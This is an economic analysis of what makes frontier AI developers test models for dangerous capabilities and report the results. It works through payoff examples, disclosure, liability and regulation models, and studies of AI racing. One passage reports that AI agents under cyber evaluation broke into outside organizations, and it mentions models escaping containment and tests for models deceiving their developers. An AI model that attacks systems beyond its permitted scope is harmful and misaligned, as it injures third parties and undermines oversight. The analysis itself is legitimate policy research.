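About 70% of the flags are false alarms, so the developer would mostly incur D for harmless models. If it could cut the test's false-positive rate from 10% to 1%, it would still test as long as D was below about 192. A reporting requirement therefore gives developers a strong reason to prefer tests with few false alarms.

If D is above 51, the developer skips the test and releases the model without strong safeguards, which raises its chance of releasing a dangerous model without them from 1% to 5%. A developer with a prior of 15% stops testing when D passes about 33, but it then keeps the strong safeguards it uses by default, so its chance of releasing a dangerous model without them falls from 3% to zero. Lost testing is therefore most worrying when the developer is confident enough to release an untested model without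 strong safeguards.

#### The gain from a clean report

A reported null result may bring the developer a gain, G, by reassuring customers or regulators. With a 5% prior, the developer now tests if

11.95 − 5 + 0.865 × G − 0.135 × D > 0

Null results are much more common than flags, so each million of G offsets about 6.4 million of D. If G is 5 million, the developer tests as long as D is below about 84 million.

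Readers who interpreted the results correctly would respond to null results as well as flags. A flag raises the probability of danger by about 25 percentage points, and a null result lowers it by just under 4. If customers' spending changed in proportion and a flag cost the developer 50, a null result would gain it 7.8. The losses and gains would cancel out on average, so the developer would have as much reason to test as it had without the reporting requirement.

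The requirement therefore reduces testing in this example only if reported flags harm the developer more, on average, than reported null results help it. This is plausible because a flag can lead to headlines or an investigation, while a null result may not reassure anyone who doesn't know how thoroughly the developer tested.

A developer that gains from reporting null results may also run tests that serve no other purpose. At a prior of 0.5%, the imperfect test can't change the release decision. But with D at 20, the developer would still run it if the gain from a null result were more than about 7.9.

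### Choosing an easier test

A developer that dislikes reporting flags can also run a test that is less likely to produce one. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies a seller that chooses its test in private and then decides whether to disclose the result. Any test may fail to produce a usable result, so a seller with a bad result can withhold it and claim the test produced no usable result.

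They show that the seller will choose the test for which silence would look worst if buyers knew which test it was. Suppose buyers expect test A, but would pay a silent seller less if they knew it had used test B. If they did know, the seller's prices with test B would average out to what the product is worth. If the seller uses test B in secret, it gets the same prices for the results it publishes and a higher price when it stays silent, so its average price is more than the product is worth.

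Sellers therefore prefer accurate and reliable tests to poor ones, other things being equal. But they only need accuracy near the point where they would switch from hiding a result to publishing it. A pass/fail test with its pass mark at that point is as useful to them as a detailed one, so they will choose it if it is cheaper or more reliable.

DeMarzo and colleagues find that this pass mark is too low. Suppose quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a quarter of tests produce no usable result. Sellers would set the pass mark at one third, so a pass would show only that the product wasn't in the bottom third. A regulator that wanted prices to reflect quality as closely as possible would set it at about 0.58.

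This model assumes voluntary disclosure, so it doesn't directly predict how sellers would respond to a reporting requirement. The payoff example can show how a similar choice might work under one. Suppose the developer could spend 2 on an easier test, one with weaker elicitation, that flags 30% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones. With a 5% prior that the developer's model is dangerous, the test would flag it only 2.45% of the time, so D is less of a concern for the developer.

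| D, the loss from reporting a flag | Net value of the stronger test | Net value of the weaker test | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.95 | 3.27 | Stronger test |
| 20 | 4.25 | 2.78 | Stronger test |
| 40 | 1.55 | 2.29 | Weaker test |
| 80 | −3.85 | 1.31 | Weaker test |
| 150 | −13.30 | −0.41 | No test |

The developer prefers the weaker test when D is between about 33 and 133. It can still truthfully report that it tested the model, but its chance of releasing a dangerous model without strong safeguards is 3.5%, compared with 1% with the stronger test.

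If readers can't tell the two tests apart, a gain from null results makes the weaker test more attractive, because the weaker test produces null results more often. If G is 10, the developer switches to the weaker test when D reaches about 23 instead of 33. Rewarding developers for null results could therefore lead them to test more but use weaker tests.

### How well the theory fits AI developers

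Sellers in these models test mainly to influence buyers. An AI developer also needs results to choose safeguards and prepare for its next model, so it may keep testing even if reporting the results hurts it. In the payoff example, improving the release decision is enough to justify the test as long as D is below 51. But a developer that has already adopted safeguards as a precaution may gain little from another test, so even a small D could deter it from testing.

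A developer interviewed for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The study also found that developers report least where bad findings could harm their reputation or attract regulators, which suggests that they expect D to be positive. But the study looked at subjects such as privacy and environmental impact, and results on weapons or cyberattacks are probably more useful to developers themselves.

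#### Who knows which tests the developer ran

Buyers in the theory can't see whether a firm has tested, but an AI developer's staff know which tests it ran, and outside evaluators know which ones they ran. This makes a bad result hard to hide, so a developer that fears one is safer not running the test. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have little incentive to mislead in their reports on models they use internally. Even if this is right, a developer that never ran a test can leave the result out of its report without misleading anyone.

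*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to let outside evaluators work inside their companies if less about the assessment becomes public. At one extreme, the public wouldn't even learn that the assessment had taken place. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same trade-off, in which more secrecy may lead to more investigation. In an intermediate option, the evaluators would publish the developer's name and the purpose and dates of the assessment but no findings, so the developer could no longer claim that no assessment had taken place.

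#### Whether readers punish silence

Voluntary disclosure puts pressure on firms to test partly because buyers distrust firms that report nothing. Dranove and Jin cite several models in which this pressure weakens because some buyers don't notice that information is missing or are naive about why it is missing. Someone choosing a coding assistant may well not notice that its system card reports no biology test. The possible victims of an attack have more reason to care, but most of them are not the developer's customers.

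Buyers' suspicion has only a small effect in the example where the test is worth more under voluntary disclosure. The test is worth 0.218 to a firm that may stay silent, and would still be worth about 0.213 if buyers treated silent firms as average. Under mandatory disclosure it is worth 0.175. Most of the test's value comes from good results, which let the firm sell to ten times as many people. But an AI developer is unlikely to win many customers by showing that its model can't help to make a weapon, and it may not even want to raise the subject. Dranove and Jin point out that makers of less harmful cigarettes were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm because the information could reduce demand for all cigarettes.

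If good news brings in few customers, voluntary disclosure gives AI developers little commercial reason to test, so there is less incentive for a reporting requirement to weaken. A regulator or a large customer could give developers a reason to test by penalizing those with no result to report. In the payoff example, each million of this penalty would raise the limit on D by about 7.4 million, because a developer that didn't test would be certain to pay it.

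*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes almost the opposite prediction to Matthews and Postlewaite. It argues that companies tend to suppress records of danger when the law doesn't require such records, and that documentation duties, combined with outside scrutiny, push companies to manage risks more carefully. Both predictions can be right because they concern different duties. A developer that only has to report the results it has can avoid a bad report by not testing, but if it has to document how it investigated each risk, the documentation would show that it hadn't tested.

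#### When a dangerous capability is good advertising

D can also be small or negative. Many of the skills a model needs to break into a network are useful for writing and securing software, so a high score on a cyber test shows customers that the model is good at work they will pay for. If the developer gained 20 from reporting a flag, the test would be worth 14.65 instead of 11.95. The developer would then have a reason to elicit the capability as fully as possible, and perhaps to exaggerate it.

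Test results that show a dangerous capability are most likely to attract customers in cybersecurity. Skill in biology appeals to fewer customers, and few people would pay more for a model because tests showed that it deceives its developer. The same reporting requirement could therefore encourage a developer to test thoroughly for hacking skills and discourage it from testing for deception.

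## Which rules give developers a reason to test

A developer that expects to lose customers or be sued if it reports a flag can hide the result, choose an easier test or not test at all. A rule that blocks one of these choices may push the developer toward another. In the payoff example, a developer with a 5% prior gains $11.95 million from using the test to decide how to release its model. The test costs $5 million and flags the model 13.5% of the time. If reporting a flag costs the developer $100 million, testing and reporting leaves it $6.55 million worse off on average than not testing.

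### Punishing developers that hide results

Suppose the developer can illegally hide a flag, and the authorities catch it 20% of the time. When caught, it pays a fine and still suffers the loss of 100 that it tried to avoid. With a fine of 50, hiding a flag costs 0.2 × (50 + 100), or 30 on average. Testing is worthwhile if a flag costs the developer less than about 51, so the developer tests and, if the test flags the model, adds safeguards and hides the flag. If the fine rises to 200, hiding a flag costs 60 on average, and the developer stops testing.

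| Fine for hiding a flag | If reporting a flag costs 40 | If reporting a flag costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Tests and hides flags | Tests and hides flags |
| 200 | Tests and reports flags | Does not test |

Under the larger fine, a developer that can accept the consequences of reporting a flag tests and reports honestly, but one that can't doesn't test at all. In the second case, the public is worse off than when the developer tested and hid the results, because a developer that hides a flag still adds safeguards, while an untested model is released without them.

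*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) studies this trade-off for products such as drugs. In the model, a firm's product is either good or harmful, and the firm can pay for a test that may reveal which. If the firm reports nothing, the public can't tell whether it has no result or is hiding a bad one. An agency then inspects the product. If the product is harmful, the agency discovers this with probability ρ, learns whether the firm knew, and imposes a fine F if it did.

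Let π be the firm's profit when it reports nothing and the agency finds nothing. Reporting a bad result earns the firm zero, and hiding it earns (1 − ρ) × π − ρ × F on average. The firm therefore reports honestly only if

F ≥ π × (1 − ρ) / ρ

A higher fine makes firms more likely to be honest. More frequent detection has a less obvious effect. When the agency is good at finding harmful products, the public has more confidence in a product if the agency has found nothing wrong with it. This raises the profit of a firm that never tested, so the firm has less to gain from a good test result. It also raises the profit from hiding a bad result, sometimes by so much that the agency needs a higher fine to keep firms honest.

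As long as firms hide bad results, raising either the fine or the detection rate makes a test less valuable to them. Once the fine is high enough to make firms report honestly, raising it further changes nothing, because nobody pays it. Raising the detection rate can still discourage testing at that point if the firm's profit rises steeply enough with public trust.

#### The case for imperfect enforcement

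Dahm and colleagues give an example in which it is better to let some firms hide results. One agency oversees two markets and must use the same fine and detection rate in both. With a detection rate of 34% and a fine of 990, the first firm tests and reports honestly, the second tests and hides bad results, and total welfare is 1,227. If the agency raises the detection rate to 36% and the fine to 1,000, the second firm's customer trusts the inspections enough to buy without a test result, so that firm stops testing and welfare falls to 933.

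The example supports tolerating hidden results less than it first appears to. Under the more lenient policy, the second firm's customer buys nothing without proof of safety, so the hidden results deceive nobody. By the paper's formulas, a higher fine with the same 34% detection rate would leave welfare unchanged. The damage comes from inspections that lead the customer to stop asking for proof. The example's profit function also violates the assumptions behind the paper's general results, as Dahm and colleagues acknowledge.

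An AI developer could face the same problem if a government institute tested models itself. Customers who assumed the institute would catch any danger might no longer care whether the developer had tested for it. Dahm and colleagues also count lawsuits and whistleblowing as forms of detection. But if a law only punishes developers for hiding results, whistleblowers have nothing to report when a developer never ran the test.

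### Letting developers test in private

A regulator could instead try to preserve testing by observing less of it. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) compares open and private testing by a company whose product a regulator may withdraw. The paper assumes that tests are free but must end by a deadline. The company and the regulator both want to keep a safe product and withdraw a dangerous one, but the regulator demands more certainty that the product is safe.

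In an invented example, 90 of every 100 such products are safe. The regulator wants to withdraw a product unless it is at least 85% likely to be safe, while the company would accept 50%. A full program of tests would prove 72 products safe and 5 dangerous. Results for the other 23 would be inconclusive, and 18 of those 23 products (78%) would be safe.

If the regulator sees all the results, it withdraws the 5 products proven dangerous and the 23 with inconclusive results. Testing therefore removes all 10 dangerous products but also 18 safe ones. With a standard of 50%, the company considers withdrawing a safe product as bad as keeping a dangerous one, so it prefers not to test. The regulator leaves the untested products on the market, because 90% of them are safe.

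If the company can test in private, it can withdraw the 5 products it knows are dangerous and say nothing about the inconclusive results. The regulator then sees 95 products with no reported problem, and since 90 of them are safe, it allows them all. Both sides are better off than with no testing.

A company with a standard of 70% would test even if it had to report the results, because it considers keeping a dangerous product on the market 2.3 times as bad as losing a safe one. The regulator would then withdraw all 10 dangerous products. Private testing would leave 5 of them on the market, so in this case it would benefit the company and harm the regulator.

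Herresthal proves that private testing can help both the company and the regulator only if the regulator is willing to keep the product on the market on the evidence it already has, and the company's standard is far enough below the regulator's. If the standards are closer, or the regulator starts out inclined to withdraw the product, private testing either makes no difference or helps the company and hurts the regulator.

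When private testing helps both sides, the regulator can do even better by checking the company's full records at random. In the example, private testing removes 5 dangerous products. A check would remove another 5 dangerous products but also 18 safe ones, a net loss of 13 to the company. The company with a standard of 50% will therefore test as long as the regulator checks no more than 5 in 13 of its records, or about 38%.

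Some AI developers may meet these conditions. American law lets them release a model unless there is a reason not to, and they would bear only part of the harm from an attack, so their standards may well be lower than a regulator's. But a regulator would need to know a developer's standard to choose between open and private testing, and can't observe it. The argument also fails for a developer that wants to release its model whether or not it is dangerous, since private testing then brings the regulator no benefit. Private testing would also keep the results from other developers and hospitals that could have used them.

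### Requiring the test

Developers have more reason to test if they face a penalty for having no result. In the payoff example with a reporting cost of 100, testing leaves the developer 6.55 worse off, so an expected penalty above about 6.6 for not testing would make testing worthwhile again. If the authorities would notice a missing test one time in three, the fine would have to be about 20. A Californian penalty of 1 million would be too small even if it were certain, while a European fine of 600 million would be enough even if the chance of receiving it were only about 1%.

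A moderate penalty also restores testing where its loss matters most. An expected penalty of 8 would persuade the developer with the 5% prior to test. At a prior of 15%, the developer would need an expected penalty of nearly 14, because its model is more likely to produce a flag. At 8, it would accept the penalty instead of testing, but that matters less because it already uses strong safeguards by default and would keep them.

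Regulators still have to check that companies run the required tests. Dahm and colleagues note that drug companies often fail to run the trials that regulators demand after approving a drug.

#### A minimum count and a minimum quality

A developer can comply with a testing requirement by running the weaker test from the earlier example, which costs 2 and catches only 30% of dangerous models. With a reporting cost of 100, running this test leaves the developer about 0.8 better off than not testing. The developer would therefore run it even without a penalty for not testing, so adding one would have no effect. To get the developer to run the stronger test, the regulator would also have to penalize the weaker one, with an expected penalty of about 7.4, and be able to tell the two tests apart.

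Polinsky and Shavell point out how limited required product tests can be. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but do not have to test them for a heavier rider or test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but do not have to test for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic.

A regulator can easily check how many tasks an AI developer ran, how many attempts it allowed and how many days it spent testing. It can't use these counts to judge how well the developer elicited the model's capabilities, because that depends on what the model would have done with tools or prompts the testers didn't try. A detailed list of required methods would help for a while, but a developer could keep following it long after better methods appeared. The EU code's "state of the art" standard avoids this problem,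 but it's harder to enforce than a required number of days.

A regulator could make test quality easier to measure by requiring each developer to run its test on a model already known to have the dangerous ability. The regulator could then set a minimum detection rate. The developer would still have to find a suitable model, and a test that worked on that model might miss the same ability in a newer one.

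#### When a weak standard lowers safety

A minimum safety standard imposed on one company can also lead another to invest less in safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Each can pay to make the product safer, which increases the revenue they share.

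In one example, final safety is 0.5 without regulation. A regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to reach at least 0.49. The developer can spend less on safety because the specialist must make up the difference, and final safety falls to 0.49. By the paper's formulas, if the two companies split the revenue equally, the developer's contribution falls from 0.25 to zero.

This doesn't happen if the standard is at or above the unregulated level. Regulating both companies can also benefit both. In another example, the standard is 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist. Final safety doubles, and both companies earn more because each can rely on the other to do its share.

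Laufer and colleagues model spending on safety itself, not on testing. Testing might be affected similarly. For instance, if a law required only the companies that build products on a model to test it, the model's developer might test less. Their results don't establish this, because developers earn money from testing differently than from improvements that customers value.

### Making developers pay for harm

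Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm its product causes no matter how careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect under this rule. Buyers know the company will compensate them in full, so they don't care how risky the product is, and a bad test result doesn't reduce the company's sales.

A company still learns from a test how much compensation it will owe, and so what price to charge. In the earlier example, 90% of buyers value the product at 5 and 10% value it at 7, while the harm is 4 or 6 and averages 5.5. Without a test, a strictly liable company sells only to the second group, at a price of 7, and keeps 1.5 per sale on average after compensation. If it tests and finds low harm, it can sell to everyone for 5 and keep 1 per sale. If it finds high harm, it sells to the second group for 7 and also keeps 1 per sale.

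Profits are the same as under mandatory disclosure without liability, so the test is again worth 0.175 per potential buyer. The cheapest test costs 0.2, so no company runs it. In this example, strict liability makes the disclosure rule irrelevant but leaves testing at the lower of the two levels.

Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies take that care and so never pay. Buyers bear the harm and want to know how large it is, so a company can lose from a bad test result. Mandatory disclosure therefore reduces the value of testing, just as it does without liability.

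Polinsky and Shavell apply the duty of care to how a company makes its product, not to whether the company tests it. A court might also apply the duty to an AI developer's testing. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue that a developer could be liable if it released a model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse and a criminal then used the model to build a computer worm. Courts also treat failure to follow industry safety standards or obey a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. Liability could therefore add to the expected penalty for skipping a required test.

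#### Insolvency and victims who are not customers

The equivalence under strict liability depends on full compensation. If a company could go bankrupt before paying, buyers would again care about its test results, and a bad result would again reduce its sales.

Limited assets also weaken the developer's own reason to test. At a prior of 1% and a harm of 3,000, the imperfect test is worth about 20.6 to a developer that must pay for all the harm. If the developer has only 500 to lose, the test is worth about 1.6, less than the 5 it costs. van der Merwe and colleagues point out more generally that damages can't give a company a financial reason to prevent harms larger than it could pay for. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms.

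The victims of an AI-assisted attack may not be the developer's customers, and they have to prove that the developer contributed to the harm. A person whose bank password was stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. A published test result showing that a model was good at such thefts could help victims connect the theft to the model, or show that the misuse was foreseeable. The developer's expected damages would then depend on what it reported, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure would no longer be equivalent, even under strict liability.

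AI developers may not face strict liability. van der Merwe and colleagues describe negligence as the default standard in American law, and courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities that carry strict liability. Some states might apply strict product liability, but courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product. It is also uncertain whether developers are liable when others misuse their systems, and states may differ on this as they do on the liability of gun manufacturers. A developer deciding this year how much to test may not learn for many years what a court would have expected.

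### Requiring approval before release

If a regulator must approve a model before its release, a developer can't sell the model without test results. The regulator's standard then affects which developers apply and how much evidence they submit. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models this for drugs. A company has a private view of how well its drug works and decides whether to run a trial and how many patients to include. The regulator approves the drug if the p-value is below a threshold α. The p-value is the probability that a drug no better than existing ones would have done at least as well in the trial by luck.

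A drug that is exactly as good as existing ones passes with probability α. If approval is worth R and the smallest permitted trial costs C, the company gains from trying its luck only if α × R is greater than C. The critical threshold is therefore

α = C / R

If the threshold is any stricter than this, only companies with effective drugs apply. Tightening it further keeps out no more ineffective drugs but discourages companies with effective ones. The best threshold is therefore no stricter than this. It may be looser if the regulator is willing to approve some ineffective drugs to get a larger number of effective ones.

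Hossain and colleagues cite a median fixed cost of about $650 million for cancer drugs. At that cost, and ignoring the cost per patient, the critical threshold is 0.13 for a drug that would earn $5 billion and 0.05 for one that would earn $13 billion. The US Food and Drug Administration commonly uses 0.05. A single threshold can therefore be too strict for drugs with low revenue and too lenient for those with very high revenue.

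The threshold also affects the size of trials. A company whose drug is worse than existing ones runs the smallest trial allowed, because more patients would only make the drug's weakness clearer. A company with a better drug weighs the cost of each extra patient against the improved chance of approval.

#### Applying this to AI

Drug companies have a reason to run sensitive trials because they must show that their drugs have an effect. An AI developer would want to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability, which is easier with a weak test. If the regulator approved every model whose test found no such ability, developers would have a reason to choose the least sensitive test it accepted.

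The regulator could reverse this by presuming that a model is dangerous until the evidence shows otherwise. For safeguards, it might require 95% confidence that the model gives harmful responses to fewer than 0.1% of dangerous requests. A developer would then need to test about 3,000 independent requests without getting a harmful response, and running fewer would not help it pass. A similar standard for the model's underlying abilities would require evidence that the test would have detected the ability if the model had it, so the problem of measuring elicitation would return.

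The cost of applying would also deter AI developers less than it deters drug companies. Suppose release is worth 100 to a developer that bears none of the harm, and the test costs 5. A test with 80% sensitivity passes 20% of dangerous models, so a developer that knows its model is dangerous would still gain 15 on average by applying, after paying for the test. To make applying unprofitable for this developer, the regulator would need a test that passed fewer than 5% of dangerous models, and would have to stop the developer from repeating the test until the model passed.

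### Asking for another test

A regulator can also ask for more evidence after it sees the first result. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2026), in *When to Request Evidence?*, find that following up on good news can be better than following up on bad news, such as a reported flag.

The paper's main example is the American system for allocating donated livers, which gives priority to the sickest patients. Transplant centers must update patients' test results on a schedule, from every seven days for the most critically ill to once a year for the least ill, and may send updates in between. An earlier study of the system's records found that centers promptly reported changes that raised a patient's priority, but waited until the deadline to report changes that lowered it.

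In the model, an agent always wants the same decision, while the decision maker wants it only if the facts at the time of the decision support it. The facts can change between the first period and the second. Each test reveals them perfectly but is costly to both sides, and the agent sometimes learns them without testing. At the moderate testing costs assumed in the main analysis, a decision maker who could trust the agent would ask for a second-period test only if it had received no result in the first.

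The agent can exploit this rule by testing early without being asked, reporting a good result to avoid the second test, and staying silent about a bad one. When the agent would profit from this, the decision maker's best policy is to request a second test after a good result or no result, but not after a bad one. The agent then gets the decision it wants only if it reports a good result in the second period, but the decision maker pays for more testing than it would with an honest agent.

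For AI, a regulator following this approach would ask a developer that had reported a null result on an earlier version of its model to test again shortly before launch. A developer that had reported a flag and accepted strong safeguards could skip the repeat. This would suit models that developers keep training after the first tests, and it would reward precautionary classification. However, Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez assume that the agent can't choose the date of the decision, whereas AI developers choose their launch dates. The regulator would therefore also have to limit how old a result could be at launch. Real tests also miss dangerous abilities, so repeating a weak one could give the regulator false confidence.

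### How the levers compare

The table shows the likely effect of each rule on how much developers test, how good their tests are and how honestly they report the results.

| Lever | Amount of testing | Quality of testing | Honesty of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for hiding results | Can fall, especially if reporting a flag is costly | May shift toward tests that rarely flag | Improves |
| Private testing | Rises if the developer's standard is far below the regulator's | Little direct effect | Falls, though random checks limit this |
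| Required tests | Rises if the expected penalty is large enough | Hard to enforce, so weak tests may comply | Silence becomes a breach, but a developer could still hide bad results |
| Strict liability | Can rise or fall, and limited assets weaken the effect | Can reward tests that find real dangers | Buyers' reactions no longer matter if compensation is full, but lawsuits still do |
| Negligence | Rises if courts treat a missing test as careless | Tends to follow industry practice | A reported flag may help victims sue |
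| Approval before release | Rises, since developers can't sell an untested model | Improves only if developers must show that the test would have found the danger | Developers gain from hiding failed attempts |
| Repeat tests after null results | Rises before launch | Results are more recent, but may be no more sensitive | Improves, since selective early reports gain less |

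## What testing costs and when a limited release replaces it

In the earlier examples, a test had a single cost of $5 million. In practice, a developer pays for staff and computing, loses revenue if testing delays the launch, and may have to deal with harm the test itself causes.

Suppose the 5 million covers only staff and computing, and the test also delays the launch by four weeks. If each week of delay costs the developer 2 million, the delay adds 8 million and the total comes to 13 million. The imperfect test is worth 11.95 million to a developer with a 5% prior, so it is worth running with no delay but not with a four-week delay. The longest delay the developer would accept is about three and a half weeks.

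The time a test takes matters only if it delays the launch. A developer can test an early version while it is still training the model, though the results may be out of date by release. Spending more to test faster can also lower the total cost. If another 2 million in staff and computing cut the delay to two weeks, the total would fall to 11 million and the test would again be worth running. A developer in a hurry may therefore spend more on testing if that shortens the delay.

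### How rivals raise the cost of delay

A developer that waits also risks letting a rival launch first. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each week of releasing a similar model, and coming second would cost the developer 40 million. Each week of delay then costs another 2 million on average, bringing the weekly total to 4 million, and the developer would accept a delay of less than two weeks.

A rival gains much of what the developer loses by coming second, so a week's delay can hurt the developer more than it hurts society. A minimum testing period, which Shevlane and colleagues suggested, would reduce this loss if it applied to every serious rival, but would reduce it less if some rivals were in countries without the rule.

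Bova and colleagues list competition among the barriers to good testing. They expect developers under competitive pressure to put most of their resources into releasing new capabilities, which leaves too few tests for the most severe dangers. The developer's estimate then falls further behind the actual danger as models improve. Rapid growth in funding and computing power also leaves less time to build new tests between models.

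A tight deadline can also affect how a developer responds to a result. Bova and colleagues describe staff who dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. More testing would not help such a developer much. These are predictions, based partly on earlier models of technology races in which a large prize for coming first leads companies to cut back on safety.

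#### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked pairs of people to play companies racing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned them more money immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split the prize.

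Winners and tied players could lose everything they had earned. The probability of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The rules make a small shortcut tempting even at the highest risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the race and earn about 99 on average, even with a 10% chance of losing everything. If both always chose Unsafe, they would earn about 7 each.

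Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. The data did not support the hypotheses they had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than the other two, with a small to moderate difference. One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the effect sizes and regressions are consistent with this result.

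The findings about racing come from exploratory analysis. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just done so. In a regression that accounted for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the fullest regression, when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result was only just significant. When a player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the coefficients suggest that being further ahead was associated with choosing Unsafe slightly more often.

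The experiment shows that people often take shortcuts when they could lose their own earnings by doing so. It can't show how much competition contributed, because every player had a rival. The players also put nobody else at risk, while a developer's decisions can harm outsiders. Companies have boards, regulators and reputations to consider, and usually several rivals.

Each player could see what the other had done, whereas AI developers know little about their rivals' tests unless the rivals publish them. If developers copy each other as the players seemed to, a reporting requirement could lead them to test thoroughly or briefly, depending on how much testing the first reports described. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend more transparency and monitoring, but they varied neither in the experiment.

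### Harm done by the tests

Cyber tests have already harmed outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The same month, Politico reported that Anthropic's models had hacked three organizations during testing, a case that *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations.

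In the payoff example, a 1% chance that the test causes a loss of 300 million would add 3 million to its cost. The test would still be worth running if it caused no delay. But the developer may count less than the full 3 million, because the organizations its model attacked would bear some of the loss. It would then spend too little on containing the test.

Thorough testing can also be riskier, because a model with tools and no refusals can do more damage if it escapes. A regulator that demands better elicitation should therefore expect developers to spend more on containment. Stopping the tests avoids this risk, but the developer then makes its next release decision with less evidence.

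### Releasing to a few users first

Developers can also learn about a model through a limited release, in which selected users get it before everyone else. Suppose a four-week limited release brings in half the normal revenue, so the delay costs 4 million instead of 8 million. If the release cost another 5 million to run and the developer learned as much from it as from the imperfect test, it would be worth 2.95 million to the developer, while the test with a four-week delay would lose money.

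A dangerous model could do harm during the limited release. If 2% of the eventual users had access and harm were proportional to the number of users, the expected loss would be only 0.3 million.

#### How many users to include

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model this choice for a developer that doesn't know how much its product harms society. In the first period, the developer decides how many people to sell to. The more people use the product, the greater the chance that everyone learns how harmful it is. In the second period, the developer either sells to the whole population or withdraws the product.

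Let u be what the product is worth to a user, after subtracting any harm to that user, and let h be the harm that each additional user is expected to do to every person in the population. The population is N. The developer's own exposure, χ, is 1 if it suffers as much as any other individual and 0 if it suffers nothing. The developer sells to everyone immediately if

u ≥ χ × h

A planner who counted everyone's losses would do so only if

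u ≥ (N + χ) × h

In a population of a million, a developer with χ = 1 would tolerate about a million times as much harm as the planner would before considering a limited release, and a developer with χ = 0 would never run one.

When expected harm is too high for an immediate full release, both the developer and the planner would start with a trial. Its size depends on the expected future gain from learning about the harm, divided by the net cost of adding one more user. The developer ignores most of the harm, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume it is also more optimistic than the planner. It therefore expects a larger gain and a smaller cost, so it runs a larger trial than the planner would. It also skips the trial in more cases.

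In an invented example, each user values the product at 10 per period. The total harm per user is either 0 or 40, with equal probability, so the expected harm of 20 is too high for a full release. A trial reveals the true harm with a probability equal to the square root of the share of the population that takes part. If both periods count equally, the planner would choose a trial with 6.25% of the population, which has a 25% chance of revealing the harm. Averaged over the whole population, this trial produces an expected net loss of 0.625 per person in the first period and an expected gain of 1.25 in the second. A developer that bore 1% of the harm would expect to lose 0.2 per user and could charge 10, so it would sell to everyone immediately.

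#### Why approval alone is not enough

If a regulator could only approve or refuse a full release at the start, it would refuse in this example, and nobody would learn whether the product was safe. If it could decide only in the second period, the developer would sell to everyone in the first. The regulator would then know the true harm and could decide correctly, but the population would have lost 10 per head in the first period to gain 5 in the second. To get the planner's result, the regulator also has to control the size of the trial.

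Guerreiro and colleagues compare three policies. The first makes developers pay for harm after it occurs. This leads to the best outcome if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator expects to pay too little. If the developer in the example thought the chance of harm was 40% instead of 50%, it would include 25% of the population in its trial. If it thought the chance was below 25%, it would skip the trial.

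Under the second policy, the regulator taxes the developer in advance for the harm the regulator expects, with a correction for the developer's optimism. This works only if the regulator knows what the developer believes. More optimistic developers pay more, so a developer would pretend to be pessimistic. Without that knowledge, the regulator could charge every developer the same tax per user. It could still make the right decision in the second period, by taxing away none or all of the revenue, but in the first period the tax would suit only the average developer.

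Under the third policy, the regulator limits the number of users in the first period, then uses the trial results to decide whether to approve the full release or order the product withdrawn. The developer sells to as many people as the regulator allows, whatever it believes about the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this achieves the planner's outcome. It also works when a developer can't pay more in damages than it earns in revenue. In that case, the first policy fails and the second sets the wrong trial size.

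This result is less decisive than it sounds, because the "best" outcome is the one that looks best given the regulator's beliefs. If the optimistic developer is right, the limit delays a useful product. The regulator also has to know how quickly a trial produces information. Everyone sees the trial's results, so the developer can't hide bad news, as it could in the economic models of reporting, where this was the main problem.

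### Giving defenders a head start

Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about its risks. They now point to Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Through the project, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations before a wider release. The UK AI Security Institute had found that the model was the first to complete a multi-step simulated network intrusion from start to finish.

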